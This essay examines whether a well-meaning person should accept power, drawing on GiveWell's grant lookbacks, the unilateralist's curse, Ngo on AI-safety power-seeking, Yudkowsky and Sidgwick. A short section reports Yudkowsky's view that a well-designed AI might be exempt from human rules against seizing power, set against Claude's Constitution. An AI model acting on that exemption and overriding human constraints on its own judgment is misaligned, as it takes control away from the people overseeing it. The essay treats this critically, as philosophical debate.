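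One reader asked why GiveWell should have to produce evidence about malaria rates when measuring them might be too hard or too expensive. Bed nets support this objection well because researchers had already tested them in many randomised trials. If the nets arrive and people sleep under them, the charity can reasonably expect fewer deaths without counting deaths each time. That prediction can still fail if people use the nets less than the charity believes, or if a place differs from those in the trials.

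Other readers said that people had trusted GiveWell because they read its reasoning and found it good, not because of the money it moved. One of them had spent years recruiting for a research institute whose secret work he couldn't evaluate. He had relied on his high opinion of its founder's philosophical writing, and on the whole he didn't regret it, because he thought good analysis was hard to fake. Hoffman answered in 2019 that people he spoke to were often surprised to learn what GiveWell had never checked. Good reasoning is evidence for Dana's second premise, that she judges well, but it is better evidence that someone can analyse charities than that they can influence a board.

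A third reply came from a reader who said that Open Philanthropy's main donors could talk to its staff whenever they liked and could evaluate most of its grants within about two years, before they had spent a tenth of what they meant to give. The reader compared them to diners who first try a restaurant because of its reputation and return because they liked the food. Hoffman pointed out that diners know at once whether they enjoyed a meal, whereas donors may never find out that a recommendation was wrong. The reader is probably right about a billionaire who can question the staff, but small donors to the new funds couldn't do that.

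### What GiveWell has checked since

In July 2025 GiveWell published its first "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a grant with what it later thinks happened. When a commenter asked how they differed from its earlier reviews, a staff member replied that GiveWell had reviewed charities' performance and assessed major failures, but had "never conducted a formal evaluation of our past grants until now", according to GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. So Hoffman's 2017 criticism was largely right, and it applied for another eight years. The table gives the results for the first two grants and a third that GiveWell examined soon afterwards.

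| Grant | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives: small payments to carers who get children vaccinated, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A for young children, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers for drinking water | 5 million users | 2 million |

The vaccination programme did better than expected mainly because it cost about $20 per child instead of $40. Vitamin A did worse because fewer Nigerian children were deficient than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received the supplement anyway. Less than two weeks after publishing, GiveWell found a mistake in its calculation. Correcting it raised its estimate of the deaths averted by all its spending on New Incentives from about 27,000 to 45,000. GiveWell also decided that its first version had been misleading, because it had counted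 money not yet spent and infants not yet enrolled.

Nobody counted these deaths. GiveWell discussed four lookbacks publicly in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), where Alex Cohen, whose team led the first ones, explained that GiveWell had no new trial of the vaccination programme and was extrapolating from an older one. For the lookback, GiveWell checked how much the programme cost and how many children it enrolled, then put the new figures into the model. This tests part of the prediction, but it would not reveal an error in the rest of the model.

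The chlorine dispensers show how a prediction can fail even when a charity does what it promised. In 2022 GiveWell recommended about $65 million for dispensers beside village water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. According to GiveWell's September 2025 *Lookback* on the grant, Evidence Action installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as planned. Evidence Action's own monitoring found 56 per cent of people using them, against a forecast of 55, but a separate study in Kenya had found much lower use. GiveWell provisionally cut its estimate of the number of users by a fifth and commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi.

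GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* reports that those surveys found only about a third as many users as the earlier figures. Evidence Action's own staff had measured chlorine by matching the colour of a water sample to a wheel, a subjective test, and they may have read it favourably. GiveWell thinks five or six such problems added up. It decided not to renew the grant in Uganda and Malawi, and its recent safe water grants all include outside surveys. The page explaining its original decision, *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, now carries a notice, as Hoffman wanted for VillageReach, that the grant was less cost-effective than expected.

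GiveWell has also re-examined the effect of bed nets. Provinces in the Democratic Republic of Congo hand out nets at different times, so its researchers could compare children born just after a campaign with those born just before. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that in rural areas with a lot of malaria, children born in the year after a campaign had 16 per cent lower mortality. If the nets did nothing, a gap that large would still turn up by chance about one time in ten. The evidence was stronger when all the groups born after a campaign were combined. GiveWell's model had implied a fall of at most about 14 per cent in the first year.

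So the check supports the nets, but imprecisely. A few months earlier, Cohen had put the fall in child mortality at about 25 per cent. The two figures may come from different versions of the analysis, but anyone who heard only the larger one would be too confident. In August 2026, GiveWell was still reviewing an outside researcher's attempt to reproduce the result and had not published the full analysis, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. The randomised trials remain the best evidence that nets save lives.

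Cohen said that GiveWell could have done this kind of analysis before, but didn't have the staff. This weakens the reply that measuring was too hard, though limited staff time is a real constraint. The work also showed that more than 80 per cent of children under one slept under a net just after a campaign, but only about half did two years later and about a fifth after three. GiveWell is now paying for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces.

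The grants closest to buying influence were the hardest to assess. GiveWell had paid an organisation called Results for Development to advise Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities with amoxicillin in stock rose from about 50 per cent in 2017 to about 90 per cent in 2022, but the government had wanted to increase supply anyway. The supply of other medicines, which the advisers hadn't worked on, also grew, though more slowly, and GiveWell took this as some evidence that the advice had helped. It couldn't be confident how much of the improvement its grant had caused, even though stocks of one drug are easy to measure. Officials said the advisers had also helped them forecast demand for bed nets and HIV drugs, a benefit nobody had planned.

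### Which criticisms still stand

Hoffman's claim that nobody had tested GiveWell's predictions is now out of date, but his complaint about counting inputs is still partly right. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* no longer gives a figure for "money moved", but it leads with the $616 million GiveWell raised and the $427 million it directed. It also gives the number of lives GiveWell expects the year's grants to save, about 86,000. This figure is a forecast, and the report presents it as one. Donors let GiveWell choose where 95 per cent of the money went, and for the first time most of its spending went to programmes outside its list of top charities, so donors are relying on its judgement more than before.

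The checks cover only a small part of the money. The first two lookbacks examined grants worth $24.5 million, less than 8 per cent of the more than $320 million that GiveWell had directed to those two programmes. That percentage understates how much GiveWell knows, because what it learned about costs and vitamin deficiency applies to some of the rest. But the amount of money it directs is growing fast. GiveWell expects to direct close to $1 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has raised the amount it will give on GiveWell's advice that year from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* admits that important gaps remain in its own follow-up of worrying data from charities.

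GiveWell now receives some outside scrutiny as well. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* examined GiveWell and continued to recommend its funds, but warned that its own evaluations had substantial limitations. Giving What We Can is one of the movement's oldest organisations and had recommended GiveWell's charities for years, so a development economist with no ties to the movement would be a more independent judge.

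Hoffman's criticism is strongest on the OpenAI grant, and nothing GiveWell has found since changes that. Lookbacks on vaccines and nets are evidence about the people who chose those programs, but they can't show whether a seat on a laboratory's board did any good. Board meetings are also mostly private, so a useful member may leave little that outsiders can check. Open Philanthropy was therefore relying on trust it had earned through other work, though this doesn't show that the grant did harm or was a bad bet.

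The assessor's assumptions also have more effect when results are hard to measure. Coefficient Giving says that for its riskier grants it has to make judgement calls about how often policy work succeeds and how long the benefits last. In 2022 it calculated that its methods made the same grants look 18 per cent more cost-effective than GiveWell's did. It corrects for this when comparing the two, but a funder that has nobody to compare itself with might never notice such a difference.

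### A fund that outgrows its checks

Suppose a new fund directs $1 million, then $5 million, then $25 million. It carefully checks what the first $1 million achieved, but never checks what the later amounts achieved.

| Round | Directed in this round | Running total | Share of total checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| Second | $5 million | $6 million | 17% |
| Third | $25 million | $31 million | 3% |

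Suppose the fund predicted that it would save one life for every $5,000, and the check confirmed that the first $1 million saved 200 lives. After the third round, the fund reports that it has saved 6,200 lives, but 6,000 of those are a forecast, because only the first $1 million was checked. If the later money saved only half as many lives per dollar, the true total would be 3,200, and the fund would still report 6,200.

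The donors who gave the $5 million had a good reason, because they had seen results. If the next donors gave $25 million because the fund had by then directed 6 million, they were relying on a measure of the fund's own activity rather than evidence that it had done any good.

Auditors often examine a small sample, and we could learn a good deal about the whole from 3 per cent of the grants if an outsider picked them at random from all three rounds. The first million is a poor sample because a new fund usually starts with the best opportunity it can find, and its founder probably watched that grant more closely than any later one. By the third round the fund may also be doing a different kind of work, such as lobbying a ministry, and even a perfect result from the first million would be almost no evidence that this work does any good.

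### What to do before asking for more

Dana can avoid most of these problems if she decides a few things before she takes the fund.

1. She should write down what she expects to happen, by when, and what would happen without her. For example, she might expect the share of children with all their vaccinations to rise from 60 to 75 per cent in three years in the districts the fund serves. If it rises from 60 to 65 in similar districts elsewhere, the fund can claim about 10 points. To find out what she adds as its manager, she has to look at how it did under the founder. If it was already gaining 10 points every three years, the money is working but she makes no difference. She should also say which result would count as a failure.

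2. She should name the person who will measure the result, and choose someone who doesn't depend on her or on the clinics for money. That person should be free to publish whatever they find. If the outcome is too vague for an outsider to measure, as it might be for a seat on a committee, she should list two or three decisions she hopes to change and ask somebody else on the committee afterwards whether she changed them.

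3. She should count costs and withdrawn claims along with successes. The costs include the good programmes she closed to pay for her own and the hours that nurses spent writing reports for her. When she stops believing in a programme, she should say so on the page where she first praised it and correct the total. If the money would have done more good elsewhere, she should count that loss too.

4. She should wait for the results before she asks for more power. Hoffman admits that waiting slows down good programmes, and in health care a delay can cost lives. So she can ask for less in the meantime. If her vaccination grants have passed an outside check, she has a good case for more money to spend on vaccinations. They don't give her much of a case for the government post, where she would also have to decide how much to spend on hospitals, cancer drugs and care for the old.

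## Weighing the claim that someone worse will take the power

Dana may doubt her own goodness, worry about what power will do to her and question what her work has achieved, and still conclude that she should take the fund because somebody worse will get it if she refuses. This is her best argument, because it only requires her to be more trustworthy than the person who would run the fund instead. The claim that somebody worse will take over is sometimes true, and Plato gave his good rulers the same reason for accepting office.

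### If power corrupts everyone

A reader made the argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on power, asking why you shouldn't take power yourself if it corrupts everybody. The reader said you would be no worse than anyone else on average, and probably somewhat better, because people who know that power corrupts should be a little harder to corrupt.

Suppose the fund saves 1,000 lives a year when Dana runs it honestly, and 600 when her rival does, because he is a poorer judge of clinics. When power has corrupted whoever is in charge, it saves 200. If each of them would be corrupt 40 per cent of the time, the fund saves an average of 680 lives a year under Dana and 440 under her rival. She should therefore take the power, even though she is no better than he is at resisting corruption. This means her third premise can be true even if her fourth is false. The argument is stronger if only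 conscientious people withdraw, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 candidates.

Another reader gave two answers. The first was that you may be able to stop anybody from having the power. When Yudkowsky decided not to make the reporter look bad, he didn't leave a vacancy for someone else to fill. When George Washington refused a crown, nobody else became king, but if he had accepted it, somebody would eventually have inherited it. (A sceptic in the same discussion wondered whether anyone had seriously offered him one.) The second was that a good ruler's successor can undo his work. One commenter thought that Marcus Aurelius's years of wise decisions probably counted for less than his mistake in leaving Rome to Commodus.

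The other answer was that you might do more good as an honest person without power than as a corrupt person with it. This helps Dana less, because if she turns down the fund, her rival will run it and may become just as corrupt. The answer works best when nobody else would hold the power if she refused. But Dana still has a personal reason to refuse, because if power corrupted her, she would lose the aims she has now, whether or not it would also corrupt her rival.

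A lot depends on whether the power would still exist without her. The founder's fund would still exist, but the offer also includes the right to pick the board, which the next manager need not have.

### When the worse person is real

*The moral problem of worse actors* (Wisor, 2014) describes a case in which somebody worse did step in. Around 2000, the Canadian company Talisman Oil owned part of an oil venture in Sudan whose revenue helped the government fight a long civil war. Under heavy pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to an Indian company that was less susceptible to such pressure and less likely to improve conditions for workers. The Sudanese government kept its revenue, and Canada, which had regularly pressed it over human rights, lost influence.

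Wisor thinks it would be absurd to ignore what a replacement will do. A chemist, for example, might prevent hundreds of millions of deaths by taking a job at a weapons laboratory and working slowly. But Wisor thinks it would also be absurd to tell an officer that he must lead a massacre of 1,000 villagers because his deputy would kill the same 1,000 and break somebody else's finger. In Wisor's view, a large enough difference between what someone would do and what their replacement would do can make it right to do something that is normally wrong, though it can never oblige anyone to commit an atrocity.

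Even when the act is permissible, it remains objectionable, and the person who does it takes on extra duties. They should say openly that it is bad, do it as harmlessly as they can, compensate the victims, and push for rules that would stop everyone from doing it. Wisor also tests whether people who make the excuse repeatedly take the wrong seriously. A company doesn't if it signs contracts with one brutal regime after another and always says that some unnamed competitor would be worse.

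Running a charity isn't wrong, so Dana doesn't need Wisor's permission to accept the founder's offer. She would need it if she had to mislead the founder to get the fund. She should also be suspicious if she gives the same excuse for the fund, then the government post, then whatever comes next.

If Dana compares only herself with the rival, she also leaves out what happens to everybody else. Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that one replacement leads to another. If Dana takes the large fund, somebody has to run her small one, and the rival will look for other work. If he ends up with the government post, a ministry will have the poor manager she kept out of the charity.

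### Goodness that conquers

In April 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a bolder case for taking power, with the motto "Let goodness conquer all that it can defend." The day before, in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, he had warned against building things too large to protect from corruption, and he didn't want readers to conclude that they should never seek power.

Habryka objects to treating innocence as the ideal of virtue. Nobody can blame you for conquering nothing, but nobody can blame the dead either. He thinks a principle is flawed if it implies that it is better to be dead than alive.

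He illustrates this with President Truman's account of a meeting at which Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, complained about his part in it. Habryka has gone back and forth over who was right. Oppenheimer's invention had escaped his control, and he spent his last years trying to prevent an arms race. But Truman couldn't quit, and agonising over the bomb would not have relieved him of responsibility for it. Habryka can imagine that Truman might have seen Oppenheimer as too afraid to face what he had done and make the best of it. If Dana refuses the fund only because she is afraid of doing harm, she protects her conscience but doesn't help the patients.

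Habryka's most disputed example is the colonisation of North America, which he chose because it is a hard case for his view. He is glad it happened because it led to American democracy, despite the smallpox, the rapes and the Trail of Tears, in which the United States drove Native American nations from their land. He doesn't say the atrocities were just. He thinks people at the time might have done the most good by trying to hold the settlers to account, and that it may even have been better to stop the first settlers. But he thinks someone who saw the horrors and would have ended the whole project was probably wrong.

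Several readers objected that the victors were judging by their own values. Many of the people who would have said it wasn't worth it died, along with their families. Habryka replied that we can compare societies without relying on either side's values, for instance by asking people which one they would rather live in. But that shows at most which society is better to live in, not that it was right to create it. As one reader pointed out, everyone might be happy only because somebody had murdered all the unhappy people. Another reader imagined AI systems that had pushed humanity aside and then polled themselves. Even if trillions of them said they were glad it had happened, that would not justify it.

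Other readers denied that the atrocities had achieved anything good, since slavery held freedom back and the Trail of Tears did nothing for prosperity. One wrote that if a brilliant doctor had a parent who abused her, a good friend would be glad she survived but wouldn't say the abuse was worth it. Habryka agreed that many of the evils were simply evils, but he couldn't see how anything as good could have happened without the settlers taking the land. He is guessing about a history that never happened, and he admits he could be wrong.

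He also has the benefit of hindsight. Another commenter noted that people described the conquests of Napoleon and Alexander as the spread of goodness too, and it is hard to see how anyone at the time could have told the difference. Habryka gives Dana a good reason not to refuse power just to keep her hands clean. But his motto applies if she is on the side of goodness, and she still has to find out whether she is.

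### What a good ruler does to the ruled

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill argues that even a good despot harms the people he rules. Mill is willing to grant that such a ruler would bring good laws, honest officials and light taxes, though he thinks this takes much more than goodness. The ruler would have to know what was happening in every district, or pick out many honest, able officials and the few people fit to supervise them.

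He objects to what happens to everybody else. Few people bother to think about a question when their answer will have no effect. Under a ruler who decides everything, people stop learning about public affairs and in time stop caring about their country. The ruler could let them speak freely and elect councils, but sooner or later most of them would disagree with him. He would then have to silence them, fight them, or give way and stop being a despot.

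Mill thought that the mild rule of the emperor Augustus left the Romans without enough spirit to rebel against the far worse Tiberius. He concluded that in any country "at all advanced in civilisation" a good despot does more harm than a bad one. He made an exception for a temporary dictator in an extreme emergency, provided the dictator used all his power to remove whatever kept the people from being free.

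The history is too sketchy to support so strong a conclusion, and a bad despot's killings can't be undone either. The words "at all advanced" are also dangerous, because a conqueror can always decide that the people he wants to rule are not advanced enough. But Mill identifies a harm that is missing from the invented figures. If Dana spends ten years deciding well which treatments each clinic should offer, the clinics' managers may stop collecting the information they would need to decide for themselves. If the rival gets the fund when she retires, they would then be less able to resist his mistakes than they were ten years earlier.

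A fund has much less power than a state, since the clinics can look for other donors. Still, if Dana takes the fund to keep out somebody worse, she should try to leave the clinics better able to manage without her.

### Ten groups that could each act alone

Often many people could take the same step, and each has to decide whether to. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can go wrong even if all of them are altruists. Suppose ten foundations could each offer to take over a poor country's vaccine supply. The offer would be a mistake whoever made it, because the health ministry would lose the ability to run the supply itself. Each foundation decides independently and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead.

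The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. In general, if each of *N* groups has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Nobody in the example is selfish or needs to be biased. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each group's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But any one group can act alone, so whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

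Fear of somebody worse can add to the danger. If each foundation worries that a more careless one will make the offer first, it may settle for weaker evidence. If this doubles each foundation's chance of wrongly going ahead to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one does so rises to 89 per cent.

The paper gives the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who acted on this fear. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's own bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American programme, because he had come to believe he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The paper leaves open whether he was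 wrong to speak. But both of the errors he believed he had made exaggerated how much worse the rival was than his own side, which favoured going ahead.

The first of the paper's three remedies is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning. This may not be possible if they don't know who the others are or if the information is dangerous, and they may still disagree afterwards.

Another remedy is for each group to correct its own estimate of how good the plan is. Its decision to act makes a difference only if all the others hold back, so it should ask how good the plan is likely to be if everyone else has judged it to be bad. In one version of the model, estimates are on a scale where 1 is the typical size of an error. A group on its own should act if its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above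 1. Real groups can't calculate this so precisely, but they can be more cautious when more of them are able to act.

The last remedy is to keep your own opinion but let the group decide what to do. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if they can't communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed the risks together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the next year.

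Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, is better than letting anyone act alone. The table compares the rules for the ten foundations, assuming each foundation also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan.

| Rule | Chance that a bad plan goes ahead | Chance that a good plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any foundation can act alone | 65% | Almost zero |
| The one with the tallest director decides | 10% | 10% |
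| At least six must agree | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | 65% |

As the last row shows, giving everyone a veto has the opposite fault, because one overcautious foundation can stop a plan that would save lives. So Dana can't make a decision safe just by requiring everyone's consent.

These figures depend on the foundations making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same misleading report, they will make the same mistake, and a vote won't correct it. It is also unclear who should vote. The ten foundations can all act, but the patients have more at stake. A foundation that has always thought such takeovers harmful may never have hired the staff to attempt one, so a vote among those able to act will lean towards acting.

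The paper discusses a further difficulty, the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. But perhaps a wider vote would have supported him, and perhaps we remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. The paper also suggests that people in the past may have been too deferential, in which case the curse would have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. These replies are fair, but Ellsberg could not have used them beforehand to decide whose votes to imagine.

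The model also assumes the value of an act doesn't depend on who performs it, whereas Dana claims the fund will do more good under her than under the rival. Somebody will run the fund, so the curse gives her no reason to leave it to the rival. The curse applies when she is tempted to do something nobody needs to do, such as taking over the vaccine supply before a worse foundation can.

### How seeking power can create rivals

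So far, nothing Dana does has affected the rival's strength. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, argues that people who try to keep control out of the wrong hands can provoke opposition that makes their task harder. He was writing about the community that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. He calls it structurally power-seeking, meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. These include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, giving jobs and grants to people who share its worries, trying to control how AI systems get their values, and trying to keep some research and AI models from being released.

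The term describes what a group does, whatever its motives. Ngo says nobody can get anything done without some power-seeking, and that the community's strategies may be right. But he thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. Its members tend to be consequentialists, for whom power is an obvious means to their ends. They feel the matter is urgent and the rest of the world will act too late. And they concentrate on elites, whose motives are much alike.

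Like Hoffman, Ngo thinks outsiders can't easily tell a sincere group from a selfish one. Outsiders know that people often rationalise seeking power, so they judge a proposal by who would gain power from it, even when the arguments for it are good. Ngo gives examples of the resulting backlash. People criticised the decision not to release some AI models and the influence of billionaire donors. Journalists wrote about the community as if it were a conspiracy. Researchers in AI ethics asked whose values the systems would have. Supporters of faster AI development formed a movement around open-source AI, which anyone can download and change.

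Ngo doesn't think the community should do everything it can to avoid backlash, since that can do more harm than the bad publicity. But damage to its reputation builds up, and an atmosphere of "us vs them" makes it harder to find out what is true. He also expects the struggle to become riskier because, as more people realise that control over AI is a valuable form of power, some who are extremely good at winning power will join in.

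He thinks the most important practical lesson may be about people who believe it is their job to make things go well. They try to control others, who might otherwise spoil the plan. The others resist, which worries the planners, so they seek more control and provoke more resistance. Dana would be in this loop if she responded to every complaint from a clinic by taking over another of its decisions.

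Ngo suggests work that gives the community more legitimacy, such as informing the public and designing ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also thinks the risks will become more obvious to everyone, so it now matters less whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more whether they are competent and can stay sensible under stress. Above all, he recommends that people come to see their job as making contributions that will help if the rest of the world cooperates.

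Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and added a note saying so after a reader complained. Another reader objected that OpenAI was seeking more power than any company ever had, and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop it. The objection is a good reason to look for what he might have left out. He did say the big AI companies are strongly power-seeking, but he spent little time on them because he thought everyone already knew it. We can't conclude from his employer's interests that his account of backlash is wrong.

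Some readers questioned the account. One thought the claim about other advocacy groups rested more on impressions than on facts, and Ngo admitted that such groups are hard to compare. Another pointed out that environmentalists met resistance because they wanted to impose costs on polluters, and would have met it however little power they sought. A third thought that asking a government to restrict AI gives power to the government rather than to the people asking. Ngo replied that outsiders can't easily check anyone's reasons for gathering power, so they will resist whatever those reasons are.

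A later review accepted his facts but argued that he had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to avoid polarisation. On this view, any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will divide the parties unless the country changes its electoral system, so campaigners must choose between attracting attention and avoiding a partisan fight. If that is right, the community would have faced organised opponents however modestly it behaved. Ngo's loop could still have strengthened them or led them to organise sooner. Nobody has measured how much of the opposition came from each cause.

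### When the claim should count

Dana first has to show that the power will exist whether or not she takes it, so she should describe exactly what she would be getting. The $100 million a year will need a manager, but the manager doesn't need the right to choose a board that will never outvote her. The government post will also exist without her. But if she proposes to set up and chair a new committee before somebody worse does, that committee might never exist unless she creates it.

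She also needs outside evidence that the rival is worse, because competing groups often misjudge each other in the same way. Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*, surveyed 2,200 Americans in two studies. In one study, Democrats thought the average Democrat valued things like free and fair elections 56 per cent more than the average Republican did. In the other, they put the gap at 77 per cent. Republicans thought the average Republican valued these things more than the average Democrat did, by 82 and 88 per cent. In fact, both groups valued them. Someone who wrongly believes that the other side will break the rules can use that belief to justify breaking them first.

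*Uncommon and nonpartisan* similarly found that voters of both parties overwhelmingly reject political violence and breaches of democratic norms. The one clear difference it found was that strong Republicans were more willing to put loyalty to the party above the Constitution in a contested election. It also describes a recent surge of antidemocratic behaviour among politicians, which their voters had not copied. So a leader can be dangerous even when most people on his side are not, and the claim that he is dangerous needs evidence about him in particular.

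People also seem to relax their standards when their own side is in charge. *It's Not Just Trump* found that Americans of both parties were more willing to support breaches of liberal democratic norms under a president from their own party. One explanation it suggests is frustration when other parts of government block the president's plans. Dana's supporters might feel the same about a board that keeps overruling her.

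Dana has to name her rival before anyone can check whether he is worse. She could then remove the names from both their records and ask someone who knows neither of them which manager did better. She should also find out what he says about her. If he is telling his friends that he must take the fund to keep it away from Dana, the two claims cancel out until someone else compares the evidence.

Finally, Dana has to show that nobody can arrange to share the power. The founder might be willing to divide the fund among three managers, or let the clinics and former patients choose most of the board. Dana can't know unless she asks, and she has a reason not to ask, since the answer could leave her with less power. If the founder agrees to a board that can overrule and dismiss the manager, the rival could do much less harm with the fund, and Dana would have a weaker reason to keep him out.

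## Choosing a rule for when to refuse power

Dana can't work through all these questions every time somebody offers her more power, and she is least likely to be fair about them while an offer is in front of her. She would do better to choose a policy beforehand. She has at least four to choose from, and she can combine them:

- judge each offer on its expected results
- never take power by cheating or force
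- refuse power unless the evidence for taking it passes a high bar
- limit how hard she maximises anything, including the good she does

A consequentialist may have reason to follow a rule instead of calculating the expected result of each act. To calculate case by case, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the answers, and picks the act with the highest total. But a nurse who wants as few patients as possible to die may do best by checking every dose with a colleague, even when she is sure of it. The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* generalizes this by distinguishing a naive consequentialist, who always aims directly at the act with the best results, from a sophisticated one, who adopts whatever motives will in fact lead her to such acts. If Dana overrates offers that benefit her, she may do worse by her own standard if she calculates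 case by case than if she follows a rule.

### A rule for corrupted hardware

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what someone like the honest revolutionary in his earlier story should do. In his terms, the revolutionary runs on corrupted hardware, which ordinary decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, doesn't account for.

An altruist may see a chance to seize power and feel that taking it would be righteous and unselfish. This feeling is poor evidence that it would be, but to the altruist it seems like a plain fact. So Yudkowsky proposes the absurd-sounding rule that people who care about their tribe should never cheat their way to the top, "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". He chose this wording over "even when it seems to" because people would reply that in their case it doesn't just seem that way.

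The rule makes more sense if we ask, as Yudkowsky does, which way of thinking has the best results when humans use it, rather than which act has the best results. He believes that humans who let the end justify the means cause awful harm, so a human who cares about results shouldn't think that way. He calls this "just consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up".

He also imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. They would need the opposite rule, that the ends do not prohibit the means. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. Following either rule sometimes leads to a worse outcome. For example, a cautious human will sometimes decide not to steal a loaf of bread that would have helped him more than the theft hurt the merchant.

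Philosophers test such rules with invented cases. In one, a train is about to kill five people, and you can save them only by pushing an innocent person into its path. Yudkowsky suggests replying that no human could be as certain of the facts as the story requires. But he thinks this reply is a dodge, because people do face such choices. Every legal system, for example, jails some innocent people to jail the guilty. He follows the usual human prohibitions without believing that they are right in themselves.

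He refers to "historical statistics" about what happens when people reason this way, but doesn't give any. One reader thought he had also left out a simpler reason for rules, which is that even unbiased people can't foresee the distant effects of their acts. Another found it suspicious that the limits he drew from human bias exactly matched the laws and customs he already lived under. That is a fair objection to his wider respect for convention. It is a weaker objection to the rule about seizing power, because there he explains why people would be biased.

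Dana would break this rule if she hid a failed programme from the founder or lied to her about the rival, however many lives she expected to save. Accepting the founder's offer doesn't break it, because nobody has to cheat for Dana to get the fund, so she needs a different test to decide whether to accept an honest offer.

### The exemption for AIs

Yudkowsky doesn't extend the rule to AIs that estimate consequences accurately. He would not be alarmed if a well-designed "Friendly AI", meaning one with good aims, judged it best to push one person in front of the train to save five. He thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation that would not appear by itself in such a system. Readers replied that biased humans would write the program, and that competition among AIs might reward corrupt behaviour whatever its origin.

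*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It says that if Claude finds itself persuaded that helping one entity gain outsized power would be good, it should treat this as "a strong signal" that it has been corrupted or manipulated. Yudkowsky was describing an AI whose designers had built it correctly, whereas Anthropic allows that training may have given Claude flawed values without Claude knowing it. Claude would then be in much the same position as the honest revolutionary.

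### Secret exceptions

Suppose Dana agrees that people in general should never lie to get power, but thinks she could safely do it once if nobody found out. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick examined this kind of reasoning in *The Methods of Ethics*, starting with exceptions that anyone could claim. A man might justify lying about how he voted in a secret ballot by arguing that the questioner has no business knowing and that distrust of such answers helps keep the ballot secret. If his reasons are good, they are good for everyone, so he has only replaced a simple rule with a more complicated one.

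Other acts seem harmless only because few people will do them. A single traveller can safely cross a bridge that a marching army might break. Celibacy would be a catastrophe if everybody chose it, but nobody expects that, so nobody objects to it. Sidgwick asks whether someone could excuse a lie in the same way, by counting on everybody else to stay honest. He can't show that this excuse always fails, but he thinks it must very rarely hold. People will go on marrying whatever they think of celibacy, but they are honest partly because they believe that lying is wrong, and that belief would weaken if they all came to accept such lies.

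The liar therefore has to keep quiet. Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. He considers this opinion itself dangerous, so those who hold it should keep it fairly secret too. He adds that ordinary people might be better off rejecting ideas that are safe only with "an enlightened few".

The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because a small elite knows the real reasons for everything and leaves the people it governs with simpler rules. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick. They think consequentialism does seem to imply that secrecy can sometimes make an act right. They also think that admitting this helps explain why we should accept the theory even while we disapprove of some of its implications.

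They may be right about the theory, but Dana's case is one of the worst places to apply it. To use Sidgwick's exception, she has to assume that she is one of the enlightened few, which is what she is trying to establish. She also has to hide her act from the people most likely to tell her that she isn't. Sidgwick saw much of this danger. He points out that other people can't restrain a secret act by disapproving of it, and that concealment usually damages a person's habit of telling the truth. He also discusses professions that let their members relax some ordinary moral rule. He thinks the members have mostly done so for their own convenience, not for the good of the community.

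### Two levels of thinking

Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, raises the further difficulty of reconciling the theorist's detached view with the experience of someone who has to live by the theory. Dana has to feel in the founder's office that lying is out of the question, and she may not manage it if she remembers thinking in her study that the rule against lying is a useful device.

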